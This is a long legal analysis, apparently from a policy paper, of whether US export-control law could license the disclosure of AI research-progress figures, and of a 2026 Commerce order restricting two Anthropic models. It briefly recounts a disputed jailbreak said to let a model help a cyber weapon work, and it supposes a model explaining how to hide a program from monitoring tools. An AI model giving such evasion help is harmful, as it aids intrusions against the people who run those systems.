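Section 734.8 lets scientists discuss their results before publication, as they usually do, by excluding technology and software that arise from fundamental research and are intended for publication. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely in their field. The researchers must not have agreed to limits on the work to protect business secrets or national security.

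A company can do fundamental research, because the Bureau of Industry and Security says the test is the type of research, particularly the intent and freedom to publish it, not the kind of institution. But an AI developer that keeps its training methods secret to stay ahead of competitors has restricted them for proprietary reasons, so any technology in them is subject to the EAR.

One of BIS's examples resembles the situation of a researcher at an AI company. A scientist in a corporate laboratory works on high-powered lasers and wants to compare results with a visiting colleague from Vietnam. The company reviews all results before publication. If the review is only to protect patent rights or proprietary information that the company gave the scientist, the results may still come from fundamental research. If the company can use the review to withhold the results, the results are subject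 to the EAR, and the conversation may need a licence.

BIS then considers the same case after the company has finished its review and cleared the results, but before they are published. If the scientist is free to publish everything without restriction and intends to do so, the information is no longer subject to the EAR. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that clears its breakdown in May for publication in June could discuss it with a foreign colleague in May.

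This may not apply to a laboratory that keeps most of its research secret. The definition requires that results are "ordinarily" published, and a single cleared figure may be an exception to the laboratory's usual practice. However, BIS's answer about the lasers depends on whether the scientist is free to publish the particular information and intends to, which favors the developer. Posting the figure before discussing it would avoid the dispute.

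Restricting part of a project does not bring the rest under the EAR. In BIS's example, an investigator removes some methods or outcomes from a paper because of security concerns, and only the removed material becomes subject to the EAR. The decision does not create a licence requirement for past exports, but later exports of the same material may need a licence. If the restrictions expire, the material can qualify as fundamental research again.

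The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not all of the information used in it. When Anthropic gave METR internal data, any technology in the data would have remained subject to the EAR even if METR's work was fundamental research. BIS takes the same view when an industrial sponsor gives university researchers information and keeps the right to withhold it from publication. Anthropic was not METR's sponsor in the usual sense, but it kept a right to redact.

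### Export, release and deemed export

Even unpublished technology does not need a licence until someone exports it. Under § 734.13, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines exporting to include sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, such as emailing it to Paris or carrying it abroad on a laptop.

A deemed export happens when someone releases or otherwise transfers technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals are not foreign persons. Letting a French engineer read technology in a California laboratory is therefore a deemed export if the engineer is on a temporary work visa, but not if the engineer has a green card. For the measurement package, the rule would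 cover the scoring programs' source code but not the compiled versions.

Under section 734.15, technology is released through either an oral or written exchange with a foreign person, anywhere in the world, or an inspection by a foreign person that "reveals" technology or source code.

The word "reveals" protects visitors to factories because they can see a machine without learning most of what its designers know. It offers much less protection when someone reads a table. Anyone who reads "batch size doubled halfway through training, 8 percent less compute" learns the whole finding in a few seconds.

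But reading a figure cannot reveal technology that the figure does not contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's online answers give some support for treating the headline figure as containing none. The Bureau says that information on the basic function or purpose of an item does not meet the definition of technology, a point it had declined to write into the regulations. It also says that a specification giving only size, weight and performance requirements likely would not meet the definition. A statement about the speed of research gives an engineer less information than either of these.

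The breakdown is harder to assess because a specialist might guess the method behind a sudden speed-up. But the table would release that method only if it contained it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet been revealed to the foreign person. If a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker causes the release, not the company that stored the data there, unless the company conspired with the hacker.

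BIS also excludes some encrypted transfers from the definition of export. Under this exclusion, a company can send or store unclassified technology abroad if it uses strong end-to-end encryption and does not intentionally store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. A release still occurs when a foreign person decrypts and reads the data.

### Six ways of disclosing a figure

These rules treat six common kinds of disclosure very differently:

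| Disclosure | Is it published? | Is it an export if the content is technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | Yes, once the public can read it | No, once it is public |
| Safety report with redactions | The visible part | Only if someone sends the hidden part abroad or shows it to a foreign person |
| Internal dashboard | No | Yes, when a foreign employee reads it |
| Confidential briefing to a US agency | No | No, if it takes place in the United States and no foreign person attends |
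| Confidential briefing to a foreign AI safety institute | No | Yes |
| Report to the EU's AI Office | Only if someone makes it public | Yes, for anything not already public |

A securities filing is a simple case once it is in the Securities and Exchange Commission's public database, but drafts are harder. Before a share offering, a company may send confidential drafts to bankers and lawyers in several countries. These drafts are not yet available to the public, and the manuscript route in § 734.7 mentions editors, reviewers, researchers and conference organizers, but not bankers. A headline figure in a draft should cause no difficulty. But if the company also gave a bank in London its method-level results to support the figure, it would be exporting technology, and the public filing would later publish only what it contained.

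Safety reports already contain sensitive findings. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that between June and August of that year OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models frequently exceeded human experts in biology. Such public statements are outside the EAR, whether or not the same information would have been controlled if shared privately. Redacted text remains unpublished. But if the company redacted the file badly and readers could copy the hidden text, that text would probably count as published too, because information posted publicly is published if the public can get it and pass it on, even if the company didn't mean to disclose it.

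If Anthropic sent an unredacted copy to the British parliamentary committee that requested it, export controls would matter only for the redacted passages, because the rest is already public. Anthropic would have to consider whether those passages contain technology and, if so, whether that technology needs a licence for export to Britain.

An internal dashboard may cause the most exports, since employees can look at it every day. Suppose the first screen shows how fast research is moving, and clicking on an area opens a table of individual methods. Foreign employees in California who read only the first screen probably receive no technology. If they open the tables, each reading is a deemed export, though most will need no licence if the methods are EAR99. Tables about chip design or breaking into computers could require a licence for employees of some nationalities.

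Using the same dashboard in a London office involves actual exports. BIS says in its answers that an American employee in Britain who connects securely to a server in the United States is not receiving an export, but a British employee's access is a release and needs the same authorization as sending the technology to Britain. A Chinese citizen in that office could receive a "deemed reexport" to China, because the EAR also cover onward releases abroad to people from other countries, with several exceptions for a company's regular employees.

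Companies can look up the nationality of their own staff, but checking their customers' nationality is much harder. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence to export two Claude models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers worldwide. (Lawyers dispute whether using a hosted model is an export at all.) A developer that offered customers a private progress dashboard would have the same problem if the dashboard contained technology that needed a licence.

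A confidential briefing to a US agency is the easiest kind of private disclosure. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that transferring technology from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person is not an export, so the developer could hand over the entire measurement package. It should still check who will attend, because disclosure to a foreign contractor working for the agency could be a deemed export. Emailing the slides to American officials at the embassy in London would also be an export, unless the developer met the encryption conditions.

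Sharing the figure in the briefing does not publish it, so any technology it contains remains subject to the EAR. If the officials put the figure in a classified report, a leak would not make that report "published" under § 734.7, which covers only unclassified technology.

If the same developer gives the same briefing to a foreign AI safety institute, it exports any technology the briefing contains. If the meeting were in San Francisco instead of London, this would still be an export, but a deemed one. A video call also counts, because it is an oral exchange. The developer would ordinarily need no licence to share EAR99 material with an institute in an allied country. It would have to check logs from a test in which a model attacked a protected computer more carefully, because they may contain listed technology.

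The developer could avoid the export question by letting the institute publish everything it receives. BIS says the EAR do not apply when a company shares proprietary information with a university and authorizes the university to publish it freely. The EAR's manuscript provision similarly excludes material sent to researchers conducting fundamental research if the sender intends it to become public. A developer that asked for a confidential briefing is unlikely to want either arrangement.

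The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. A developer that sends a report to the office in Brussels exports any unpublished technology in the report to Belgium. If an official from another member state reads the report, that may be a deemed reexport. BIS excuses this if the office was entitled to receive the technology and the developer could have exported it to the official's country without a licence or under a licence exception. Passages the developer has already posted online are outside the EAR, so the developer can limit the problem by publishing most of the report and sending a short confidential annex.

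A European legal duty to report would not remove the need for a US licence, because under § 734.12 complying with either foreign law or the EAR does not excuse a person from complying with the other. European law could therefore require a developer to send the AI Office a table that US law barred it from sending without a licence. In practice this would happen only if the table contained listed technology that needed a licence for Belgium, or if BIS had told the developer by letter that it needed one.

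## Orders to a single company without a list entry

Unlisted technology rarely needs a licence, but BIS can require one company to get a licence for specific exports by describing them in an "is informed" letter. The technology need not match any entry on the Commerce Control List, so it doesn't have to be "required" for a listed item. It only has to be subject to the EAR. For unpublished information, that depends mainly on whether the information is "necessary" for the development, production or use of some item.

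In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The department withdrew the letter eighteen days later, before any court had ruled on it.

### How the letters work

Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports based on who will receive an item and how they will use it, and several of its sections provide for these letters. The June letter relied on § 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under paragraph (b), BIS may inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela.

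"Any item" includes EAR99 items, so the "required" test does not apply. A table of training methods that matches no list entry could need a licence from the day the company receives the letter.

The section is narrower in other respects. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff. A "military-intelligence end use" is the development, production, maintenance or similar handling of certain military items meant to support such an organization. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement under this section is close to a ban.

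BIS can act quickly and privately. Under another clause in Part 744 (eCFR), it can give notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

BIS has regularly used the letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government does not publish the letters, though a public rule often follows. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure whether BIS has already sent one about research results.

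### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter's main instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before any export of the models, including deemed exports. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. It applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and the company shut off both models for all customers within hours.

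The dispute behind the letter was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Kessler later told Congress that BIS had acted on an evaluation of the risks rather than on a phone call.

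Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm alert, identifies § 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) as the letter's two legal grounds. The second is part of ECRA's provision on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* allows interim controls, and gives as an example telling a person that an export needs a licence.

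But those interim controls apply only to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public notice and comment period. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process and what military-intelligence use it had found. If the department had not followed the process, the second ground was weak, and the order depended on § 744.22.

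Legion LegalTech, a litigation-technology startup and Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit on June 23 in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and other laws.

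On June 26 Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

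On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining controls and announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government had not won the legal argument, but it kept the power. S&P Global reports that in July Kessler warned that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers bypass the government's voluntary process for sharing them before release.

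### Models, outputs and access

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal authority for the order is plausible, but only for some of what the order may have controlled. Model weights fit export law best because they are technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.

A second possibility is that some of the model's outputs are "information necessary" for controlled items. Rozenshtein argues that this could be true of answers that help an adversary carry out cyberattacks, for example. A third possibility is that any foreign use of the model is an export, but Rozenshtein finds this far from clear.

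The argument about outputs uses the same test that applies to progress figures. Suppose a user asks Fable how to hide a program from a particular monitoring tool, and the model gives a working method. The answer contains the same information as an engineer's memo and could fall under 4E001.c, the entry on developing intrusion software. An answer about holiday plans contains no technology, so the argument supports a licence requirement for only some answers. To justify blocking all of them, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

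*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, replies that the letter named the two models but did not mention outputs or specify which controlled items the outputs would help anyone develop. The answers a user will receive in the future also don't exist yet, so an open account gives at most potential access to them, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

The essay also discusses distillation, which means training a new model on many answers from an existing one. The Commerce Department might argue that foreigners who can use a model can extract its technology this way. But engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover finished programs.

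These are good objections to Lutnick's letter, but a more careful letter could avoid some of them. For example, it could require a licence for "instructions for developing intrusion software", whether a person or a model wrote them. The company would then have to screen answers instead of shutting down the model.

Mayer Brown also notes that the letter does not identify any item for which the models are necessary. The firm adds that the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". That is true of most technology entries on the control list, but the definition of technology uses "necessary", and a letter under § 744.22 does not depend on a list entry. Whether "required" or "necessary" applies determines how much unlisted technology BIS can control by letter.

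For the same reason, one of Legion's arguments seems weak. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint stated that no current export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without a classification. Legion had a better case on whether there was an export, which BIS does need. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, as the basis for BIS's long-held view that remote use of software is not an export.

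### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill suggests that BIS lacks clear power over remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress on June 30, according to Mayer Brown. The firm reads the bill as a judgment by legislators that BIS needs more authority, and Rozenshtein draws a similar conclusion.

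The inference is reasonable, but a court might give it little weight. In 2022, a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce could not restrict exports to it over human rights abuses because a pending bill would have added that power. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (Katsas, 2022). Congress may pass a bill to settle a dispute about a power an agency already has, and a bill that has not become law cannot create a clear legal limit.

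The bill would make little difference to progress figures anyway, because anyone who reads a figure on a remote server has already received it.

### Whether a letter could name progress figures

A model's code and weights are items, so the main doubt about the June order was whether using a model is an export. With a progress figure, the doubt is whether the figure is technology, and therefore an item. If it is, sending an unpublished figure to a foreign government is clearly an export. A letter under § 744.22(b) adds a licence requirement to items that are already subject to the EAR, but it cannot turn other information into an item.

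BIS therefore could not lawfully use this section to control the headline figure, "our research moves twice as fast as a year ago", if nobody needs that figure to develop a model. Whether it could control the breakdown by month and research area depends on how loosely it reads "necessary". If helping a rival choose what to work on is enough, the breakdown is EAR99 technology and a letter could cover it. The loose reading would matter most for a letter, because there would be no list entry to narrow the result.

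The method-level results and the experiment logs are much easier to cover, because both probably contain EAR99 technology even on a fairly strict reading. A letter could require a licence for "unpublished results showing the effect of changes to training methods", and the developer would have little basis for arguing that the description named no item. A letter could also cover the test tasks if the developer needs them to choose between versions of a model. The scoring code is software, so a letter could cover its export whether or not it counts as technology.

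BIS would also have to find an unacceptable risk that the information would reach military intelligence in one of the named countries. In one way this ground suits a progress figure better than a chip, because an intelligence agency would especially want a figure that shows how large the American lead is. The section covers items diverted to such an agency as well as items used in military equipment, so BIS would not have to show that anyone could build a weapon with the figure. The agency's interest could help BIS show a risk of diversion, but it would not make the figure "technology."

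The risk of diversion could also justify restricting exports to friendly countries, since a table sent to London might leak to Beijing. But § 744.22(b) refers to "specific exports", and Mayer Brown describes its use for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person as unprecedented. A letter about one table and three named recipients would be easier to defend.

The second ground in the June letter would be harder to use. Under § 4817, the government would first have to identify measures of AI progress, or something that includes them, as an emerging technology. The section also can't be used to control technology described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), the provision in the sanctions statute that protects "informational materials". The Harvard essay is broadly right that the EAR lack this protection, but § 4817 applies it to controls based on that section. The protection has exceptions, but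 a written report on the speed of research looks much more like informational material than a running model does.

BIS could not use either ground to control a figure the company has already published. If BIS follows its own guidance on publication, the company could also respond to a letter by posting the figure online. Few companies would want to post a table of training methods.

A letter about progress figures would be much less disruptive than the June order, because Anthropic could not sort millions of users by nationality but can easily check who is about to receive a report. The letter would burden foreign employees who use internal dashboards and foreign bodies that want confidential access, such as the British parliamentary committee that asked for METR's unredacted report. Under a presumption of denial, that committee might never receive the affected pages.

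### Support by US persons

BIS also has a control that can apply even when no item is involved. Section 744.6, listed in the eCFR as *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, bars American citizens, permanent residents and companies anywhere in the world from giving unlicensed "support" to specified foreign work on nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, or to military intelligence in the countries covered by § 744.22.

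Some forms of support involve an item, such as shipping foreign-made parts between foreign countries. Support also includes performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of the listed uses or users, even if no item or technology is involved.

An American researcher would need a licence to estimate how fast American laboratories are improving under a contract with the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff, because the work would benefit a military-intelligence end user. This would be true even if the estimate relied only on published benchmark scores, which are not technology. Even the headline figure could be part of prohibited support if an American company supplied it under such a contract.

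BIS wrote "assist or benefit" in § 744.6 when it wanted to cover anything helpful, but it used "necessary" in the definition of technology. This is one more reason to think that information does not meet that definition just by being helpful.

BIS would be stretching the control on support if it applied it to a research group for publishing a progress index, even if the group knows that Chinese military intelligence reads it. The section's examples of support include buying, selling, financing, transporting and negotiating, which advance a particular programme or customer, whereas the index is published for everyone. Read literally, the control might still cover the group, because the section expressly excludes published information only from its rules on chip manufacturing.

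BIS can also send individual notices under § 744.6, telling a US person that an activity needs a licence because it "could involve" support. It has used this power broadly for chips, informing all US persons in the same section that they need a licence for certain work connected with advanced chip factories in China, on the ground that the work could involve support for weapons of mass destruction. By similar reasoning, BIS might tell an AI developer not to brief a Chinese company with links to military intelligence, whatever the briefing contained. BIS would find it much harder to connect a briefing for British legislators or the EU's AI Office with any of the listed uses.

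The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the control on helping military intelligence in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Congress later gave BIS power over Americans' activities relating to foreign military, security or intelligence services. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed using that power to cover support for ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies. The text in force in August 2026 did not include these additions. They would greatly increase the number of foreign organizations that an American could not advise on AI progress, but they would still depend on who benefits rather than on the content of the information.

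### What the courts can review

A company that thinks BIS has misread the word "technology" cannot bring the usual challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows judges to set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. Section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most functions under ECRA from that Act's provisions on rule-making and judicial review.

The company can still claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Millett, 2022) shows how hard such a claim is to win. FedEx had paid penalties of $370,000 and $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped customers make illegal exports. It then argued that the Commerce Department could not punish a carrier for aiding a violation that the carrier did not know about. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case and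 called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. It held that an ordinary mistake of law is not enough and that a challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute.

Eleven days later, the court applied the same standard in the textile company's case. The company, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, argued that ECRA's provision on the Entity List referred to threats such as weapons and terrorism but not to human rights. Katsas replied that ECRA separately authorizes any other action that is "necessary to carry out" its purposes and that the law does not prohibit. Courts also defer to the executive on national security, and Katsas doubted whether a claim of this kind can rest on an agency's breach of its own regulations.

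A judge might decline to consider whether BIS had followed the regulations and its own guidance. That would hurt a company that received a letter about its progress figures, because many of its best arguments come from those texts, including the contrast between "necessary" and "enhance", the limits on release and the narrow definition of military intelligence.

The company would do better to rely on the statute. ECRA's definition of technology also uses the word "necessary". The company could argue that a bare rate of research is not an item, so the government has no power under ECRA to license its export. This is a stronger argument than the textile company's, because that dispute was about the reasons for restricting exports, and nobody doubted that the exports were items. The government would answer that "necessary" is open to interpretation and that judges should defer to its reading.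 The company might win on the headline figure, but it would probably lose on the breakdown, where the loose reading of "necessary" is at least arguable, and almost certainly on the method-level results.

A letter that relied only on § 4817 would be more open to legal challenge. The statute specifically requires the technology to be identified first, with public notice and comment, and the protection for informational materials is an express prohibition. The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act removes neither. But if the letter also cited § 744.22, as the June letter did, a court could uphold it on that ground alone.

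Constitutional claims also remain possible. The trial judge in the FedEx case considered the company's due-process claim on its merits, though FedEx lost. A company could also disobey a letter and contest the penalty, since § 4821(a) makes an exception for civil-penalty proceedings, but it would risk criminal charges if it was wrong.

A developer that already keeps its research results secret would have little reason to take that risk or to sue. Anthropic obeyed the June order at once, though it disagreed with the order, which shut down its most advanced products. Obeying a letter about its unpublished progress figures would disrupt its business far less, and might give it a convenient reason to refuse requests for those figures.

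## What a rule written to cover progress figures would need

An "is informed" letter binds one company and usually stays secret. To control AI progress figures more generally, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could write a public rule that adds an ordinary entry to the Commerce Control List, adds a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, or controls the figures as an emerging technology under 50 U.S.C. 4817. Under all three options, the figures would still have to meet the definition of "technology."

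### How far the statute stretches

ECRA gives BIS a little more room to define "technology" than BIS has used. The EAR definition uses the word "means", while the statutory definition, as printed in the U.S. Code, uses "includes". Lawyers often read "includes" as introducing examples, so BIS could argue that Congress left it free to add information that is merely helpful. The argument is respectable for the breakdown by month and research area, but weak for "our research moves twice as fast as a year ago", which few people would ordinarily call technology.

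BIS could also answer the objection that a research programme is not an item. Under ECRA's definitions (on FindLaw), technology is itself an item, so a training method can be one. The breakdown arguably concerns the development of such methods, though researchers could develop them without it.

BIS could even write an entry that names a new activity, because the EAR definition reproduced by DTSA extends to "other terms specified in ECCNs". An entry for information necessary for the "evaluation" of AI models would cover the test tasks in the measurement package, because nobody can run the evaluation without them. It would not cover the headline figure, which is a result of the evaluation. To include that figure, BIS would have to name an activity such as "assessing the speed of AI research", and a court might well find that circular.

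### An ordinary list entry

BIS controlled model weights through an ordinary entry, 4E091. 50 U.S.C. 4813 (reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Additional authorities*) requires the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items in consultation with other departments, but it sets no test for adding an item.

ECRA's statement of policy is the closest thing to a test. Under that policy, BIS should use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy, and only as far as necessary. It should focus them on items that could seriously threaten national security, avoid harming American leadership in science and technology, and make clear which items it controls.

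The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed several of these points when it created 4E091. It cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyber operations. It also delayed compliance for four months, partly to protect American technological leadership. A finding about progress figures would need an extra step, because a figure can at most help a rival build a capable model sooner and can't help anyone design a weapon.

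ECRA also requires a process for deciding whether foreign supplies of a comparable item make an American control ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the existing process in its *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is badly out of date and in May 2026 still listed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries". The process covers only items that BIS controls for national security reasons. An exporter can ask BIS to remove a control by giving evidence that the item is available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

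Because anyone can copy a figure, the dispute would be about quality rather than quantity. A research group in London can calculate the trend in Anthropic's public benchmark scores, and its result may be close to the company's own headline figure. It can't reproduce the breakdown, which depends on internal records. The foreign-availability test would therefore tend to remove controls on the headline figure but not on the breakdown. The President could override a finding of foreign availability but would then have to negotiate with the foreign government to end that availability, which in this example would mean asking Britain to stop the group from publishing the trend.

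### A temporary entry in the 0Y521 series

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the 0Y521 series for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. The "Y" stands for the product group, so a temporary entry for technology is 0E521. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (BIS, 2012) requires the Commerce Department to get the agreement of the Defense and State Departments to add an item, and to find either that the item gives the United States a "significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy reasons justify control.

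This test suits progress figures fairly well, because privately knowing how large the American lead is could itself be an intelligence advantage. But BIS said it intended a "fairly high threshold" and did not expect to move many EAR99 items into the series.

An entry requires a licence for every country except Canada, and BIS reviews applications case by case. BIS does not propose these entries in advance, because exporters could then send the item abroad before the control begins. Companies can comment afterwards but can't use the usual appeals process. The control lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the United States has proposed a matching control to a multilateral group such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. After that, the head of BIS must determine that any further extension serves national security or foreign policy.

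Temporary entries are controlled for regional stability, so the foreign-availability procedure for national security controls does not apply to them, but ECRA's general policy on leadership and foreign supply still applies.

The closest precedent in AI is a control on software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs for training a neural network to find objects in satellite pictures and similar data. A program was controlled only if it had all four of these features:

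- a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object, such as a vehicle
- a way of standardizing the examples' scale, color and rotation
- training of the network on those examples
- identification of objects by matching their rotational patterns

The rule took effect on the day BIS published it. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* points out that releasing the source code to a non-Canadian foreign worker in the United States required a licence, even if that worker had created the software. Under a similar entry for progress figures, a French researcher in San Francisco might need a licence to see a table of their own results.

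The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The group did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited meetings in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control for a third year. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a June 2026 copy of the list, still gives January 6, 2023 as the date the software becomes EAR99 and shows no later amendment, so the control has apparently lapsed. The list contains no technology under 0E521.

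### A control on emerging technology

A rule under § 4817 would begin with the interagency process and public comment period that the section requires. Under the text on FindLaw, the agencies must consider how a technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Foreign Technology Analysis* notes that Congress did not define "emerging technology". Even so, a progress figure fits badly into the process for identifying such technology. The agencies can ask how far China has developed a training method, but it makes little sense to ask that about Anthropic's rate of progress. They would probably identify the training methods as the technology and treat the figures as information about those methods.

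Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must require a licence to export it to at least the countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The State Department must propose a multilateral control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing a US-only control.

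The greatest difficulty is the protection for informational materials in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which limits controls under § 4817. The same provision protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The government could argue that a sensitive breakdown has value and so falls outside the protection for personal communications, but the breakdown would still look like informational material. The protection for informational materials has an exception for exports controlled under two older provisions, but Congress repealed both in 2018. The government would presumably argue that ECRA controls have replaced them, and a company would argue that the exception now covers only acts prohibited by the espionage laws.

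### Whether the rule could reach publication

None of the three routes would affect a figure a company has already published. When a commenter worried in 2012 that temporary entries would capture university research, BIS replied that these entries could contain only items subject to the EAR.

A rule limited to private disclosures could leave the exclusion for published information unchanged. A developer that wanted to brief a foreign safety institute could then avoid applying for a licence by posting the figure online. To prevent that, BIS would have to add an exception to § 734.7, as it did for gun files. Section 4817 could hardly support such an exception because it protects informational materials.

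A licence requirement for publication would also face serious First Amendment objections, because courts are very suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. A sentence about the speed of research is much more clearly speech than model weights are. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

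### A sample entry

Suppose BIS chose the temporary route and wrote the following entry, which is invented:

> 0E521 No. 1. Information showing the rate at which research improves artificial intelligence models trained using 10^26 or more operations, or how much any method or research area contributes to that rate.

If the research concerns models above the threshold, the four sample disclosures come out as follows:

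| Disclosure | Do the words cover it? | Does ECRA allow BIS to list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | Yes | Probably not |
| Breakdown by month and area | Yes | Only on a loose reading of "necessary" |
| Method-level results | Yes, if they show a method's contribution | Probably |
| Measurement package | The logs, if they show rates or contributions; not the unused test tasks or the code | The logs, largely |

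A rule on progress figures would not cover the test tasks, because they produce no rate until someone runs them. The scoring code is software, so BIS would need a separate entry for it under 0D521.

The entry covers the headline figure only because it starts with "information". Entries in group E normally control "technology", and if BIS used that word, the requirement that the information be "necessary" would exclude the figure again. But BIS probably has no power to list the figure even if the entry says "information".

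The wording also covers ordinary benchmark scores. Suppose a developer's best models scored 150 in January 2025, 160 in January 2026 and 170 in July 2026. Anyone with these three scores can work out that the rate of progress doubled from 10 points a year to 20. If the developer privately sent the latest score to a customer in Paris before release, the developer could need a licence.

Earnings statements and safety reports would have the same problem. A company might tell its bankers in London, in a draft earnings statement, that AI had halved the time its researchers need to improve a model. It might also tell an outside reviewer, in a draft safety report, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, as Anthropic said in its public risk report. Both statements show a rate. The final versions would be outside the EAR once published, unless BIS also narrowed the exclusion for published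 information. In that case, the public versions could need licences too.

If BIS exempted benchmark scores, earnings statements and safety reports by name, a developer could put the headline figure in any of them.

### Narrowing the words

BIS could narrow the entry by setting a threshold, such as research at least twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on defensible choices of method, so the same research could fall above or below the threshold. BIS would have to prescribe a calculation, as it did for training operations in 4E091. Even then, the rule would cover "twice as fast" but not "1.9 times as fast", although a rival would learn almost the same thing from both.

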